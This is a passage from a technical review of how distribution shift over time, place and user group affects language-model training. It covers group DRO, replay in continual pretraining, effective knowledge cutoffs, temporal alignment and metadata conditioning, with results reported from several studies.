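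| Training | Accuracy on the worst group, ordinary | Accuracy on the worst group, group DRO | Average accuracy, ordinary | Average accuracy, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Until the model fits its data | 65.7% | 66.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| Stopped early | 66.0% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 81.4% |

Group DRO made almost no difference to the fully trained model, because the model's training loss was already near zero in every group. With early stopping, it raised accuracy on the worst group by 11.7 points and lowered average accuracy by 1.4 points. A stronger L2 penalty, which worked well in the study's image tests, did not help BERT.

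Pretraining a large language model is different because the model usually processes each text only once and never comes close to predicting every word correctly. It still has to make trade-offs, so weights should matter. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Data Schedule*, tested this on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 26.25 billion tokens of general knowledge and 3.75 billion of mathematics. Doubling the weight on the mathematics loss, with the same data, raised the score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 27.67 to 38.59. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from 31.40 to 32.27.

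The mathematics gain is too large to dismiss easily, and it shows that weights can strongly affect language-model training. The knowledge gain is less certain because most results in the study come from single runs. The skew was also between subjects that each had plenty of examples, which is easier to correct than skew involving a region with only 100 reports.

Instead of weighting the loss, developers can show the model examples from the rarer group more often. Replay does something similar with older data. *Upsample or Upweight?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared weighting with repeated sampling in translation models that had about 56 million English-Czech sentence pairs but only 600,000 English-Romanian pairs. Both approaches have the same average effect on each training step, but weighting made the steps noisier, with a variance between batches of 2.25, compared with 0.62 for repeated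 sampling. Given enough training, both reached the same loss.

The model learned faster with repeated sampling, but when Romanian was paired with French, it overfitted the Romanian examples, meaning it learned details of those sentences that did not help with new ones. Showing a flood classifier each of B's 100 reports five times would carry the same risk, because it adds no new floods. To address this, the researchers sampled the rarer language heavily at first and returned to its natural frequency later.

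Developers can also set the weights according to the model's progress. DoReMi, a method based on group DRO, trains a small model to find the sources on which it performs worst relative to a reference model, then uses the result to set the data mix for a larger model. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) explains that these weights can fluctuate widely when training uses each text only once, so finding a stable mix may require a large part of the training data.

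Evidence from fine-tuning on human preferences is weaker. Zhu and colleagues trained classifiers to estimate how closely each response resembled those that people preferred, then used the estimates as weights in a form of DRO. The win rate of a model with 8 billion parameters rose from 72.9% to 75.4%. The win rate of another with 7 billion rose only from 74.8% to 75.4%, which is less than the reported variation in either figure.

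### What the model's representation leaves out

Weights can correct only for differences that the developer or the model can detect. A language model works from a representation of a text, such as an embedding, and Lin and colleagues point out that this representation can lack relevant information for two reasons. The text may never have contained the information, such as the age of the person who wrote a post, or the representation may omit something that a human reader would notice in the text. The resulting error is called omitted-variable bias.

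Suppose that 90 of B's 100 flood reports come from towns and 10 from villages, although half of B's floods hit villages. The classifier is right on 75% of the town reports and 25% of the village reports, which averages to the 70% it scored on B. Its accuracy on all of B's floods is 50%, so its accuracy on the whole target population is 72.5%. A developer who weights by region alone will still estimate 82.5%, ten points too high.

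Lin and colleagues limit the size of this error with a bound that they adapted from Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*:

|bias|² ≤ ρ² C_Y² C_D² σ² ν²

The terms have the following meanings, with their values in the example:

- σ² is the mean squared error in predicting the loss from the representation alone (0.064).
- ν² is the mean squared weight, using weights that depend on the representation alone (2.78).
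- C_Y² is the share of σ² that the omitted variables would explain (0.035).
- C_D² is the proportional increase in the mean squared weight if the weights also took account of the omitted variables (1.6, since it would rise from 2.78 to 7.22).
- ρ is the correlation between the changes that the omitted variables would make to the predicted loss and to the weights. It is 1 here, because villages need both a higher predicted loss and a higher weight.

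The product is 0.01, and its square root is 0.1, which is exactly the ten-point error. (Lin and colleagues print ρ as a squared correlation, but the bound requires the correlation itself, as Chernozhukov and colleagues define it.) An omitted variable does not bias the estimate if any of its three terms is zero. For example, if the classifier were equally accurate in towns and villages, C_Y would be zero, and the shortage of village reports would cause no bias.

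Because the weights average 1, the effective sample size is the number of examples divided by ν². In the flood example, 1,000/2.78 gives the effective sample size of about 360 found earlier. Greater visible skew also increases the largest bias that hidden skew can cause. If B's share of reports fell to 1%, ν² would rise to about 25, and the largest possible bias would triple even if the other terms stayed the same.

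A developer can estimate σ² and ν² from the data, but not the other three terms, which depend on the missing information. Lin and colleagues suggest estimating plausible values for those terms by hiding some known features and measuring the effect, or by comparing the representation with a richer one. This works only if the truly missing information matters about as much as the information used for the comparison.

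The first experiments used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, and MATH, a set of competition problems that were probably in its training data. The target was a set of altered problems. Some kept the original reasoning and changed only details such as numbers, while others required different reasoning. The standard doubly robust estimate overestimated GPT-4.1's performance on both kinds, and by more on the problems that required different reasoning.

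The researchers then compared several models and word lists as sources of the representation. The problems with different reasoning differed from the original set by design, but most of the representations missed the difference. They gave a ν² close to 1, which corresponds to an effective sample size almost as large as the original sample and would normally suggest that the two sets were very similar. GPT-4.1's own representation gave a much higher ν² and the lowest estimate of what was missing. A large effective sample size can therefore be a sign of a poor representation.

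One word list, Empath, gave a large negative estimate of ν². A mean of squares cannot be negative, so the estimate was invalid. Lin and colleagues interpret this as a possible sign of a severe lack of overlap.

They also trained models to minimize the worst loss that the bound allows. In 100 trials on Amazon reviews, the data shifted from musical instruments to office products, and the researchers hid a random selection of ten features that determined the right answer. The new method's advantage over doubly robust training grew with the strength of the hidden features. However, the researchers knew that strength exactly, and a developer with a real stream would not.

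Two further tests used real labels and tried 11 values for the product ρC_YC_D, where zero means ordinary doubly robust training. One test moved from sentences their writers meant to be positive to ones meant to be negative, and the gain was greatest at about 0.8. The other test, on detecting hate speech, moved from Reddit comments to comments on Gab, another social media site, and the gain was greatest at about 0.06. In both tests, assuming too much hidden skew eventually made performance worse.

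The best value differed more than tenfold between the two tests, so a developer couldn't safely copy a setting from one stream to another. All three training tests also used simple linear models on features from word lists, so they don't show that the method would improve a large language model.

### Why counts cannot reveal unreported events

The weights in the flood example relied on knowing that each region had half of the floods, which nobody could have learned from the reports alone. Wu, Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Graph-Based Prediction Models for Data Debiasing*, express the problem as y = n(1 − p), where y is the number of reports, n is the true number of events and p is the proportion that go unreported. If y is 100, there may have been 100 floods, all reported, or 1,000 floods, a tenth of them reported. Infinitely many other pairs of n and p fit equally well.

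A larger stream doesn't solve this, because a better estimate of y doesn't separate n from 1 − p. Repeated counts could help in principle. If the same 100 floods happened every year and newspapers reported them all, the count would never change. If 1,000 floods happened every year and each had an independent one-in-ten chance of being reported, the count would typically vary by nine or ten. But the number of real floods also varies from year to year, and Wu and colleagues note that older estimates of this kind were highly sensitive to small fluctuations in the counts.

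An independent record provides firmer evidence. Suppose river gauges detected 50 floods in B and newspapers reported five of them. The reporting rate is then about 10%, so 100 reports suggest about 1,000 floods. This estimate assumes that newspapers are equally likely to report floods with and without a gauge nearby. If gauges, like reporters, tend to be near towns, the true reporting rate will be lower and the number of floods higher.

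Without such a record, researchers have to rely on assumptions. They can use a prior, a range of plausible values for the reporting rate based on earlier knowledge. Wu and colleagues instead assume that neighbouring areas, or areas with similar reporting habits, have similar reporting rates. They also assume that measured features of each area, which for floods might include rainfall and terrain, largely explain the true number of events. If a town and its neighbours all have far fewer reports than those features predict, the method can attribute the shortage to under-reporting.

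Even with these assumptions, the reports do not determine the true counts. If the true count were twice as high everywhere and the reporting rate half as high, the reports would be the same and neighbouring areas would still have similar rates. To get a single answer, Wu and colleagues require a formula for the true counts that cannot be scaled up or down uniformly, which rules out the freely adjustable constant that such formulas usually include. The estimated total number of events therefore depends on this requirement as well as on the reports.

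Even with the true number of events, we could correct only B's total weight. We would still use the reported floods to represent the unreported ones, so the omitted-variable problem would remain.

### Early tests on real changes of time and place

Tests on naturally occurring shifts have been less encouraging than the theory. WILDS, a 2021 collection of ten datasets, included differences between hospitals and changes of time and place in satellite images. Models performed substantially worse under the new conditions, and existing methods for handling distribution shift did not close the gap. In 2022, Wild-Time compared 13 methods on five datasets ordered by date, including one of news. Performance fell by an average of 20% between data from the training period and later data.

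A likely reason is that Group DRO protects against new mixes of groups already in the training data, and next year's news is not a mix of previous years' news. It contains people and events that could not have appeared earlier, so overlap fails and no reweighting of old articles can make up for their absence. Sagawa and colleagues' improvement with BERT was on groups that each had at least 1,500 training examples. The later language-model experiments covered subjects, languages, human preferences and a change of website, so they provide little evidence about how robust training would perform in a new year or an unreported region.

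## Training experiments on data ordered by time

Web crawls carry dates, so researchers can train a model on the pages available up to a certain point and test it on pages from before and after. Because they choose which periods the model learns from, they can measure how much drift worsens the model's performance and how well different remedies work.

### One model for each year

Thomas and colleagues also tested how the drift they measured in three Common Crawl collections affects models. For each year of each collection, they trained a separate model with 411 million parameters (adjustable weights) on about 8.2 billion tokens from that year alone, then measured its loss on pages from every year.

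Some years' pages are easier to predict than others, so raw losses would be misleading. The researchers used excess loss instead:

excess loss = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

L(s, t) is the loss on pages from year t for a model trained on pages from year s, and L(t, t) is the loss on the same pages for a model trained on year t. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model trained on 2014 has a loss of 3.1 on pages from 2020, and a model trained on 2020 has a loss of 3.0. The excess loss, L(2014, 2020) − L(2020, 2020), is 0.1. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. The perplexity is about 22 for the 2014 model and 20 for the 2020 model.

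In all three collections, excess loss was smallest for neighbouring years and grew smoothly as the years got further apart. It was also larger when a model trained on an earlier year was tested on a later one than the reverse, probably because a 2020 crawl still contains many pages about 2014, while a 2014 crawl has nothing about 2020. The harder case always applies to models in use, because people ask their questions after the training data ends.

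Part of the excess loss may come from changes in how the data was collected, since Common Crawl's coverage has been wider from 2017 onward, so early and late years differ in coverage as well as date. The models were small and the researchers used a single random seed, but the results agreed across the three collections, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

A developer might leave out distant years if they are less useful. Thomas and colleagues compared training on all pages up to a given year with training on only the last five years, then tested both on the following year. The five-year window usually gave lower perplexity on web pages and on biomedical papers from the PubMed database. On papers from the preprint server arXiv, neither choice had a clear advantage. Choosing between the two based on the most recent year's test results gave the better option in 97% of cases, but on web pages,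 using five-year-old results did so in only 51%, little better than chance.

Recent data also helped in shorter rounds of training. Thomas and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to classify the causes of software vulnerabilities, using the same number of labelled examples either from all years before the test year or from only the latest of those years. Accuracy on the test year was an average of 2.63 percentage points higher with examples from only the latest year. All of these tests used data from the year after training, so they give little evidence of how much accuracy the model lost on older material.

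### Updating one model 113 times

In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) measured both the gains and the losses from repeated updates. They trained a model on 114 monthly releases of Common Crawl, called dumps, one at a time, covering May 2013 to July 2024. To keep later data from affecting earlier dumps, they removed duplicates only within each dump and left out a common quality filter that had been trained on pages from every month.

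The models had 1 billion or 3 billion parameters. In the largest runs, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 440 billion tokens. The first 110 billion came from May 2013, followed by about 2.9 billion from each of the 113 later months. The researchers tested successive versions of the model on held-out pages from the whole period.

They scored each version by its regret, which is its loss on a month's pages minus the loss of an oracle model on the same pages. The oracle had trained on all 114 dumps together, including months that the tested version had not yet reached. Averaging the regret over different months gives three scores:

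- Current regret covers the month that the model has just trained on.
- Backward regret covers earlier months and rises when the model forgets.
- Forward regret covers months still to come.

A regret of 0.082 means that perplexity is about 8.5% higher than the oracle's. Regret can be negative because the oracle trained on only 220 billion tokens, half as many as the largest runs.

### Schedules, penalties and replay

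The simplest way to reduce forgetting is to change the model less in each round. The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each training step. In plain cyclic training, the learning rate rises at the start of each month's data and then falls along a cosine curve. A decaying schedule also lowers the peak from one month to the next, so later months change the model less. Even for plain cyclic training, the best peak was one-thirtieth of the peak used in the initial training on data from May 2013.

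Li and colleagues also tried two methods that penalize changes to the model. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) penalizes differences between the new model's outputs and those of the previous month's version. Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC) penalizes changes to individual weights, more heavily for weights that matter more for older months.

Replay changes the data instead. Let B be the number of tokens in a round, t the number of months so far and α the share of the round that goes to the newest month. The newest month then supplies αB tokens, and each older month supplies:

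(1 − α)B / (t − 1)

At month 114, setting α to 1/2 gives the new month 50% of the tokens and each of the 113 older months 0.44%. In a round of 2.9 billion tokens, that is about 1.46 billion from the new month and 13 million from each older one. Setting α to 1/t instead treats all months alike, so the new month gets 0.9%, or about 26 million tokens.

The table gives the results for the 3-billion-parameter model trained on 440 billion tokens. The last row describes a developer who retrains from scratch about every two years and always uses the latest model.

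| Method | Backward regret | Current regret | Forward regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cyclic training | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| Decaying schedule | 0.058 | −0.002 | 0.148 |
| LwF | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| EWC | 0.055 | 0.011 | 0.152 |
| Replay, α = 1/t | 0.001 | 0.044 | 0.164 |
| Replay, α = 1/2 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.151 |
| Replay, α = 1/2, decaying schedule | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.154 |
| Retraining every two years | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 |

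Plain cyclic training did best on the current month but forgot the most. LwF made no difference to the averages. EWC and the decaying schedule each removed about a third of the forgetting but did worse on current pages. Replay removed nearly all of the forgetting. Giving every month an equal share of the training data left too little new text, so this setting has the highest current regret in the table. An earlier study of image-and-text models recommended equal shares, but it had a tenth as many rounds, so each new month's share was much larger.

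A single model updated with half replay and a decaying schedule did about as well on past months as models retrained every two years, and better on current and future months. Its advantage on current pages comes partly from its newer data, since the retrained models can be almost two years out of date. The seven retrained models used 1.16 trillion tokens in total, about 2.6 times as many as the updated model.

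That saving applies only if a developer wants an up-to-date model throughout the eleven years. A developer who needed only one model in July 2024 could have trained it from scratch on 220 billion tokens, half as many as the updated model used. When Li and colleagues limited the updated model to 220 billion tokens as well, its backward regret rose to 0.025, so replay did not fully match retraining on the same number of tokens. The updated models also did slightly worse than the oracle on 22 general tests of knowledge and language. The closest used half replay without the decaying schedule and scored 50.1, against 50.6 for the oracle.

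Forward regret was far larger than forgetting in every row, and replay made it slightly worse. Forward regret is an average over all later months, up to eleven years ahead, so it would be smaller for the next month alone. Neither replay nor reweighting can supply data about future events, so the only remedy in the experiment was to keep training as new months arrived.

### Why no single amount of replay suits every subject

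The web pages in these tests came from the same dumps as the training data. Li and colleagues also tested the models on answers from a mathematics question-and-answer site and its programming counterpart, Stack Overflow, and on the manuals for successive releases of the programming libraries NumPy and PyTorch. The table shows current regret with and without replay, both with the plain cyclic schedule.

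| Test | No replay | Half replay |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics answers | 0.030 | −0.008 |
| NumPy manuals | 0.070 | 0.038 |
| Stack Overflow answers | 0.045 | 0.065 |
| PyTorch manuals | −0.002 | 0.032 |

Replay improved results on mathematics and NumPy but worsened them on Stack Overflow and PyTorch. The same was true for both past and future months, so replay did not simply trade performance on new material for performance on old material.

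The difference comes from when the useful pages appear in the data. For mathematics, dumps from before February 2016 were the most valuable. NumPy dates from 1995, and models trained without replay got better at its manuals until about 2016 and then lost that ability. PyTorch came out in 2016, so replaying pages from 2013 to 2015 used training tokens on text that didn't cover it. Adding the decaying schedule to half replay raised the regret on PyTorch further, to 0.070, because it also slowed learning from the later months that covered the library.

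Models needed less replay to retain encyclopedic facts than the web results would suggest. On a test built from Wikipedia's archives, models trained without replay remained competitive even on facts that had not changed. They often performed best on a month's facts years after training on that month's dump, which suggests that later dumps repeated those facts.

Choosing α therefore means choosing a target population. A service for mathematics students would benefit from more replay than one for programmers, and a general assistant needs a compromise between them. Li and colleagues suggest replay ratios that adapt during training, but their experiments used fixed rules.

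Replay also corrects only the imbalance between months. If 90% of each month's flood reports come from region A, 90% of the replayed reports will too, and testing on pages from the same crawls would not reveal this skew.

### Newer work on what to replay

Drawing old pages at random can waste training on material that the model still predicts well. *When to Review* (2026) proposes a scheduler based on spaced repetition, the study technique in which people review a flashcard just before they are likely to forget it. The scheduler keeps a review record for each training example and uses it to choose which old examples to show at a given step. On a skewed stream, this could help the model remember rare subjects that it would otherwise forget quickly. It could also waste reviews on garbled text that remains hard to predict. Distributionally robust training has the same problem.

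Average scores can hide forgetting, because a model that gains 12 correct answers out of 100 after an update and loses 5 still shows a 7-point rise in accuracy. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* measures acquisition and forgetting separately by scoring the same questions before and after an update. It measures forgetting on questions about the period before the model's original data ended, and acquisition on questions about the period after it.

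The study tried between two and nine learning rates for each model, with fewer trials for the larger models because of the cost, and reported the best result. Its results therefore show how updates perform when the learning rate is well tuned. Li and colleagues were stricter and tuned their settings on only the first ten months of data, as a developer without access to future data would have to.

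*Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) describes a model with 4 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens of web text in chronological order, more than twice as many tokens as in the largest runs of 2025. The researchers wanted models for economic research that contain no information from after a chosen date. Because fine-tuning could still introduce later events, they also filtered the fine-tuning datasets, which reduced one set of programming exercises from 106,790 examples to 100,114.

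The order of the training data may affect which facts a model gives. Thomas and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Pilchen and colleagues, which found that training in chronological order made a model's facts more up to date. Most developers instead mix data from all periods, and the model then has to infer which period a question is about.

### Why models answer from the wrong year

When the answer to a question has changed, most of a model's training text about it may be out of date. Suppose 100 training pages name a football club's manager. Eighty pages from before 2020 name the old manager, and 20 more recent ones name the new manager. Without any clue to the date, a model that predicts this text as well as possible gives the old manager a probability of 80%. A user who asks today will probably get the wrong name, even though the right one is in the training data.

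Developers usually state a cutoff, the date when a model's training data ends. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) defines a separate effective cutoff for each source, which is the date of the version that best matches the model. To find it for Wikipedia, the researchers collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited articles from April 2016 to April 2023 and looked for the month on which the model had the lowest perplexity.

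RedPajama, a model with public training data, had a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023 in that data. Its effective cutoff for Wikipedia was nevertheless around the middle of 2019. When the researchers searched the training data, they found that more than 80% of the Wikipedia articles in it were versions from before 2023. Two things had gone wrong:

- New Common Crawl dumps contain many old pages. A 2023 dump can include copies of Wikipedia articles that date back to 2016.
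- Software for removing duplicates missed articles that differed only in small details, such as spacing or citation numbers, so old versions stayed in the data many times over.

Removing duplicates more thoroughly doesn't always help. The Pile, an older training collection, includes its March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times by design, and models trained on it closely matched Wikipedia as of that month. When Cheng and colleagues tested a model trained on a version without duplicates, its effective cutoff moved earlier, because the extra copies had outweighed old articles from the web. Repeating a recent source therefore worked here as a form of importance weighting by date.

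The gap also appears in later models. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* lists perplexity-based dates next to the actual end of each model's training data:

| Model | End of training data | Date with the best perplexity match | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | September 2020 | March 2020 | 6 months |
| RedPajama-7B | June 2023 | June 2019 | 48 months |
| Llama 3.2-3B | December 2023 | May 2019 | 55 months |
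| OLMo 2-7B | December 2023 | September 2018 | 63 months |

OLMo 2 can still contain information from the last five years of its data despite the 63-month gap. The same study also estimated the current year from the verb tenses that a model associates with different years, and got 2024 for OLMo 2. The perplexity match shows which period's text dominates, so it is a poor guide to the latest event that a model can describe.

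Questions about dated events can show when a model's reliable knowledge ends. *LLMLagBench* (2025) estimated this date as September 2023 for GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with public weights, although OpenAI gave a cutoff of July 2024. When asked for its cutoff, the model answered September 2021. It declined to answer 5.9% of questions about events before the estimated boundary and 32.2% of questions about later events, so it still attempted most questions about a period for which it lacked reliable knowledge.

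*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge may extend a few months past its stated cutoff. The paper's example is an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which gave its cutoff as October 2023 and denied knowing about anything later. Testing such a model on events after the stated date may therefore test its memory. The release date is a safer limit, since the weights normally don't change after release.

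### Attaching dates during training

One way to prevent confusion between periods is to give the model the date of each text during training. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (Dhingra, Cole and colleagues, 2021) used this form of metadata conditioning, which means training with labels attached to each document. The dates improved the model's memory of facts from the training period and made its confidence about later facts more appropriate. The researchers could also update the model with new data without retraining it from scratch. In the football example, dates would let the model learn that both managers are right answers, each for a different period.

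*TiMoE* (2025) trains a separate expert model on each slice of time. For a question with a date, the system combines only the experts whose data comes from that date or earlier. Developers can add an expert for a new period without changing the old ones, so the new training cannot overwrite what those experts learned. But a subject that is rare in every slice may be harder for these experts to learn than for a single model trained on all the slices.

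Both methods need dates that show when the text was written. Cheng and colleagues' findings show why crawl dates are a poor substitute, since they would label a new copy of a 2016 Wikipedia article as new text.

### Moving a finished model to a chosen year

Most existing models were trained on text without reliable dates, so researchers have looked for ways to get them to answer with knowledge from the right period after training, which is called temporal alignment. In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) built a test of 20,148 questions from Wikipedia tables, each with at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. They scored answers by F1, which here measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

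LLaMA 2, Meta's 70-billion-parameter model with a cutoff of September 2022, matched the answers for 2019 best. It scored only 17.2 against the answers for 2022, and 55.9 when the researchers compared each response with whichever year's answer fitted best. Some of that increase comes from having many more chances to match, but the higher score suggests that the model often gave an answer that had once been right.

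Zhao and colleagues first added "as of year 2022" to the question, along with five example questions and their answers for that year. This raised the score to 27.4. They also fine-tuned the model on 5,000 questions with answers for 2022 but no mention of the year, which raised it to 27.9. Fine-tuning scored only slightly higher than prompting, but it worked when users didn't state a date.

The improvement probably did not come from new facts in the fine-tuning data. The training and test questions came from different Wikipedia pages, and the gain was no larger for test questions that resembled the training questions. Fine-tuning on answers from random years did not shift the model's answers towards the present. The gain was larger for popular subjects, which the model had probably seen more often. Temporal alignment seems to help a model use facts it has already learned, so it would do little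 for a region that the stream hardly covers.

Even after fine-tuning, LLaMA 2 was hard to align to 2022. It was easiest to align to 2019, probably because the web did not yet have many pages about the most recent years. A model's training data covers the latest months thinly, even when sources are selected without bias.

In *Temporal Alignment of Time Sensitive Facts with Activation Engineering*, Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2025) changed the model's activations, the lists of numbers each layer produces as the model processes text, instead of its weights. They ran "2022" through LLaMA 2, recorded the activations, multiplied them by a chosen factor and added them to the activations for the user's question at the same layer. In the best version, they also subtracted the activations for "recent" and repeated the addition at several layers.

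The table shows the scores of the 70-billion-parameter model against the answers for 2022.

| Method | Zhao and colleagues | Govindan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Question without a date | 17.2 | 13.0 |
| Year in the prompt | 27.4 | 16.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 27.9 | 17.7 |
| Steering activations | not tested | 19.1 |

Steering did best in the second study, but the alternatives tested were weak. The prompt named the year without including example answers from it, and the fine-tuning adjusted only a small set of added weights. Govindan and colleagues expect full fine-tuning to do better. They also developed their settings partly on 1,000 of the test questions. In a comparison using 13 billion parameters and full fine-tuning, steering scored 12.9 and fine-tuning 13.7.

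Preparing the activations for steering takes 0.05 seconds, while fine-tuning takes 10 to 30 minutes. A service could therefore switch the model to a different year for each question, but it would need access to the model's internal activations, which companies that sell a model over the internet rarely give.

Text about ancient periods is scarce. *Ticktack* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2025) encoded years by their position in the 60-year cycle of the traditional Chinese calendar, which spreads the data more evenly than ordinary year numbers do. On questions that ranged from prehistory to 2025, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 reached 58.5% accuracy with this encoding, compared with 37.6% after ordinary further training. Qwen2.5-3B, a smaller but newer model, improved only from 67.3% to 67.6%. The encoding groups together years that are 60 apart, such as 1965 and 2025, and it adds no text about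 the periods that lack it.

### Attitudes that change over time

The questions in these tests have answers that someone can look up by year. Public opinion is harder, since web pages rarely state what share of a country held a view at the time. *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 10,360 pairs of survey results. Each pair gives the results for one question in one country in two different years. The surveys cover 72 countries and run from 1985 to 2022. The models had to predict the percentage of people who chose each answer.

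The researchers measured change by how far the answers moved along the response scale, where 0 means no change and 1 means everyone moved from one end to the other. In Bangladesh, for example, the share of people who called army rule "very bad" fell from 70.1% in 1996 to 38.9% in 2018. Across all four answers, the change was about 0.25, which is in the study's highest category. "Very bad" was still the most common answer, so a test based only on the most common answer would have recorded no change.

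Where opinion had shifted at least moderately, a model's predictions for the two years were both closer to the same survey in 80% to 87% of pairs, depending on the model. Each prediction was closer to the survey from its own year in only 9% to 15% of pairs. The models did better at predicting the direction of large shifts, but underestimated their size.

When the question had no date, the predictions matched the newest survey best in only 46% to 48% of cases. Adding the year made 20% to 44% of predictions more accurate but a similar share less accurate. On average, adding the year helped only for older years when opinion was very different. A prompt that brings out recent facts may therefore fail to bring out recent attitudes, perhaps because the training text seldom connects attitudes with dates.

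The study used models that were already trained, so it cannot show whether the mix of periods in their training data caused the errors. For each model, Saha and colleagues excluded the quarter of question-and-country combinations with the worst undated predictions, so a lack of information about a country is a less likely explanation.

The errors also differed by region. In the World Values Survey, one of the study's two sources, when opinion was stable, predictions were accurate in both years for 71% to 73% of pairs in Western countries, the Middle East and North Africa, and sub-Saharan Africa. The same guess can be right both times if opinion doesn't change. When opinion shifted strongly, accuracy in both years fell to 35% for Western countries and to an average of 16% for the Middle East and North Africa and for South and Southeast Asia. A test restricted to stable opinions would have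 missed most of this regional difference. The gap after strong shifts was smaller in the other source, the International Social Survey Programme, where accuracy in both years was 30% for Western countries and 23% to 29% elsewhere.

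## Training experiments on data divided by place and user group

Researchers have also trained models on text from one place or group of users and tested them on text from another. Some of these experiments measure how much the mismatch affects performance. Others try to reduce that effect by labelling text with its origin or adding data from similar places.

### Fine-tuning on one group's prompts

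Seegmiller and Preum call their experiment LENS. From WildChat, they took the first prompt and reply of about 479,000 conversations that had been classified as English, and they divided these in three ways:

- By time, into 12 equal parts in date order, which they call months.
- By user group, according to when users first appeared and how many prompts they sent per day. An IP address stood in for a user, and eight groups had enough data.
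- By place, using nine cities and regions, including California, Paris, Moscow and Tokyo.

The researchers fine-tuned three base models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on each of 27 training sets, which made 81 models. Pairing each training set with test prompts from elsewhere gave 192 combinations: 64 for time, 56 for user group and 72 for place.

Each model was compared with an oracle model, which started from the same base model and was trained on the same number of examples. The oracle's examples either included data from the same month as the test prompts or came entirely from the same user group or place as the test prompts. For every combination, both models answered 100 test prompts, and OpenAI's GPT-4o picked the better answer or declared a tie.

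The researchers also measured how much the prompts differed, mainly with a score called MAUVE. They turned 1,000 prompts from each collection into embeddings, grouped similar embeddings into clusters and counted how often each cluster occurred in each collection. MAUVE compares each set of frequencies with various mixtures of the two and combines the results into one number. The score ranges from near 0 for collections with little in common to 1 for collections that are alike. Random samples from all of WildChat scored 0.96 against each other.

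The table shows the averages for the three base models. The last column leaves out ties.

| Split | MAUVE | Lost to oracle | Beat oracle | Tied | Lost, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% | 54% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% | 98% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% | 99% |

Seegmiller and Preum summarise these results as a "73% average loss", which is the share of comparisons lost across all 192 combinations, not a 73% fall in accuracy. GPT-4o recorded only which answer was better, so a model whose answers were always slightly worse than the oracle's would lose every comparison, even if most users never noticed the difference.

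The 44% for time is also only slightly higher than the share of comparisons that two equally good models would each lose with the same number of ties, which is about 41%. The models trained on older prompts did worse than their oracles, and the gap tended to widen as the time lag grew, but it was small on average.

### Why the loss rates are hard to compare

MAUVE does not predict which kind of split does the most harm. Prompts from different user groups were more alike than prompts from different times, yet models tested on a different user group lost about twice as often as models tested on a different time. Tokyo and Californian prompts had a MAUVE score of 0.54, the same as the average for time splits, but a model trained on Tokyo prompts and tested on Californian ones lost 77% of its comparisons. A developer who used one MAUVE threshold to flag every kind of change would get misleading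 results.

Part of the discrepancy comes from how the oracles were trained. In the time tests, an oracle for month 7 drew its examples from months 0 to 7, while the model it was compared with might have drawn from months 0 to 3. About half of the oracle's examples then came from the same four months as the other model's, and only an eighth came from month 7. In the place tests, the oracle trained only on examples from the test location, and the other model trained on none from there. The time tests therefore compared more similar models, which would make the losses smaller even if changes of time and place were equally harmful.

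Almost every model trained on data from one user group or place lost on prompts from the others. Better training data in some groups can't explain such lopsided results, because each model was tested on other groups' prompts as well as its own, and a model with generally better data would have won on both.

The oracles may have learned the habits of particular users. Seegmiller and Preum removed duplicate prompts, but they don't mention keeping each user's prompts together in either the training set or the test set. They also found that heavy users often reused templates. If one heavy user supplied many of a state's prompts, the oracle could have trained on near-copies of the test prompts. The published examples are consistent with this: both prompts from Massachusetts ask for a "vividly detailed" story, and both from Pennsylvania ask for a script about college sports. The oracle's advantage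 would then come partly from training on a few people's requests, and it would shrink on prompts from new users in the same state.

Language may also have contributed to the place results. One of the example prompts from Paris is in French, although the data was supposed to be English.

The judge is another source of uncertainty, because language models can favour an answer for appearing first or second. The researchers told GPT-4o to ignore the order, but they don't report swapping the answers to check whether it did. A strong order bias would probably have shown up in the time tests too, where the results were close to even.

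Seegmiller and Preum could have helped separate these explanations by training two models on separate samples of Californian prompts and comparing them on further Californian prompts. The two models should win equally often, so any imbalance would reveal a fault in the comparison. Repeating the test with different users in each sample would show how much the oracle gains from being tested on users whose prompts it was trained on. They used random samples only to calibrate measures such as MAUVE, and they report no loss rate for two models trained on the same distribution. The experiment is good evidence that fine-tuning on data from the wrong group can put a model at a disadvantage, but it doesn't establish how large the disadvantage is.

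### Training with web addresses

LENS did not test models trained on a mixture of places. A mixture gives the model more to learn from, but the model must then infer which text applies to which users. Labels can help, as dates did in the experiments on time.

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, developed a method called MeCo. For the first 90% of training, they put the web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each document and trained the model to predict only the document. For the last 10%, they removed the domains so that the model would learn to work without them. Without this last step, a model tested without domains averaged 50.3 on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 55.7 for an ordinary model.

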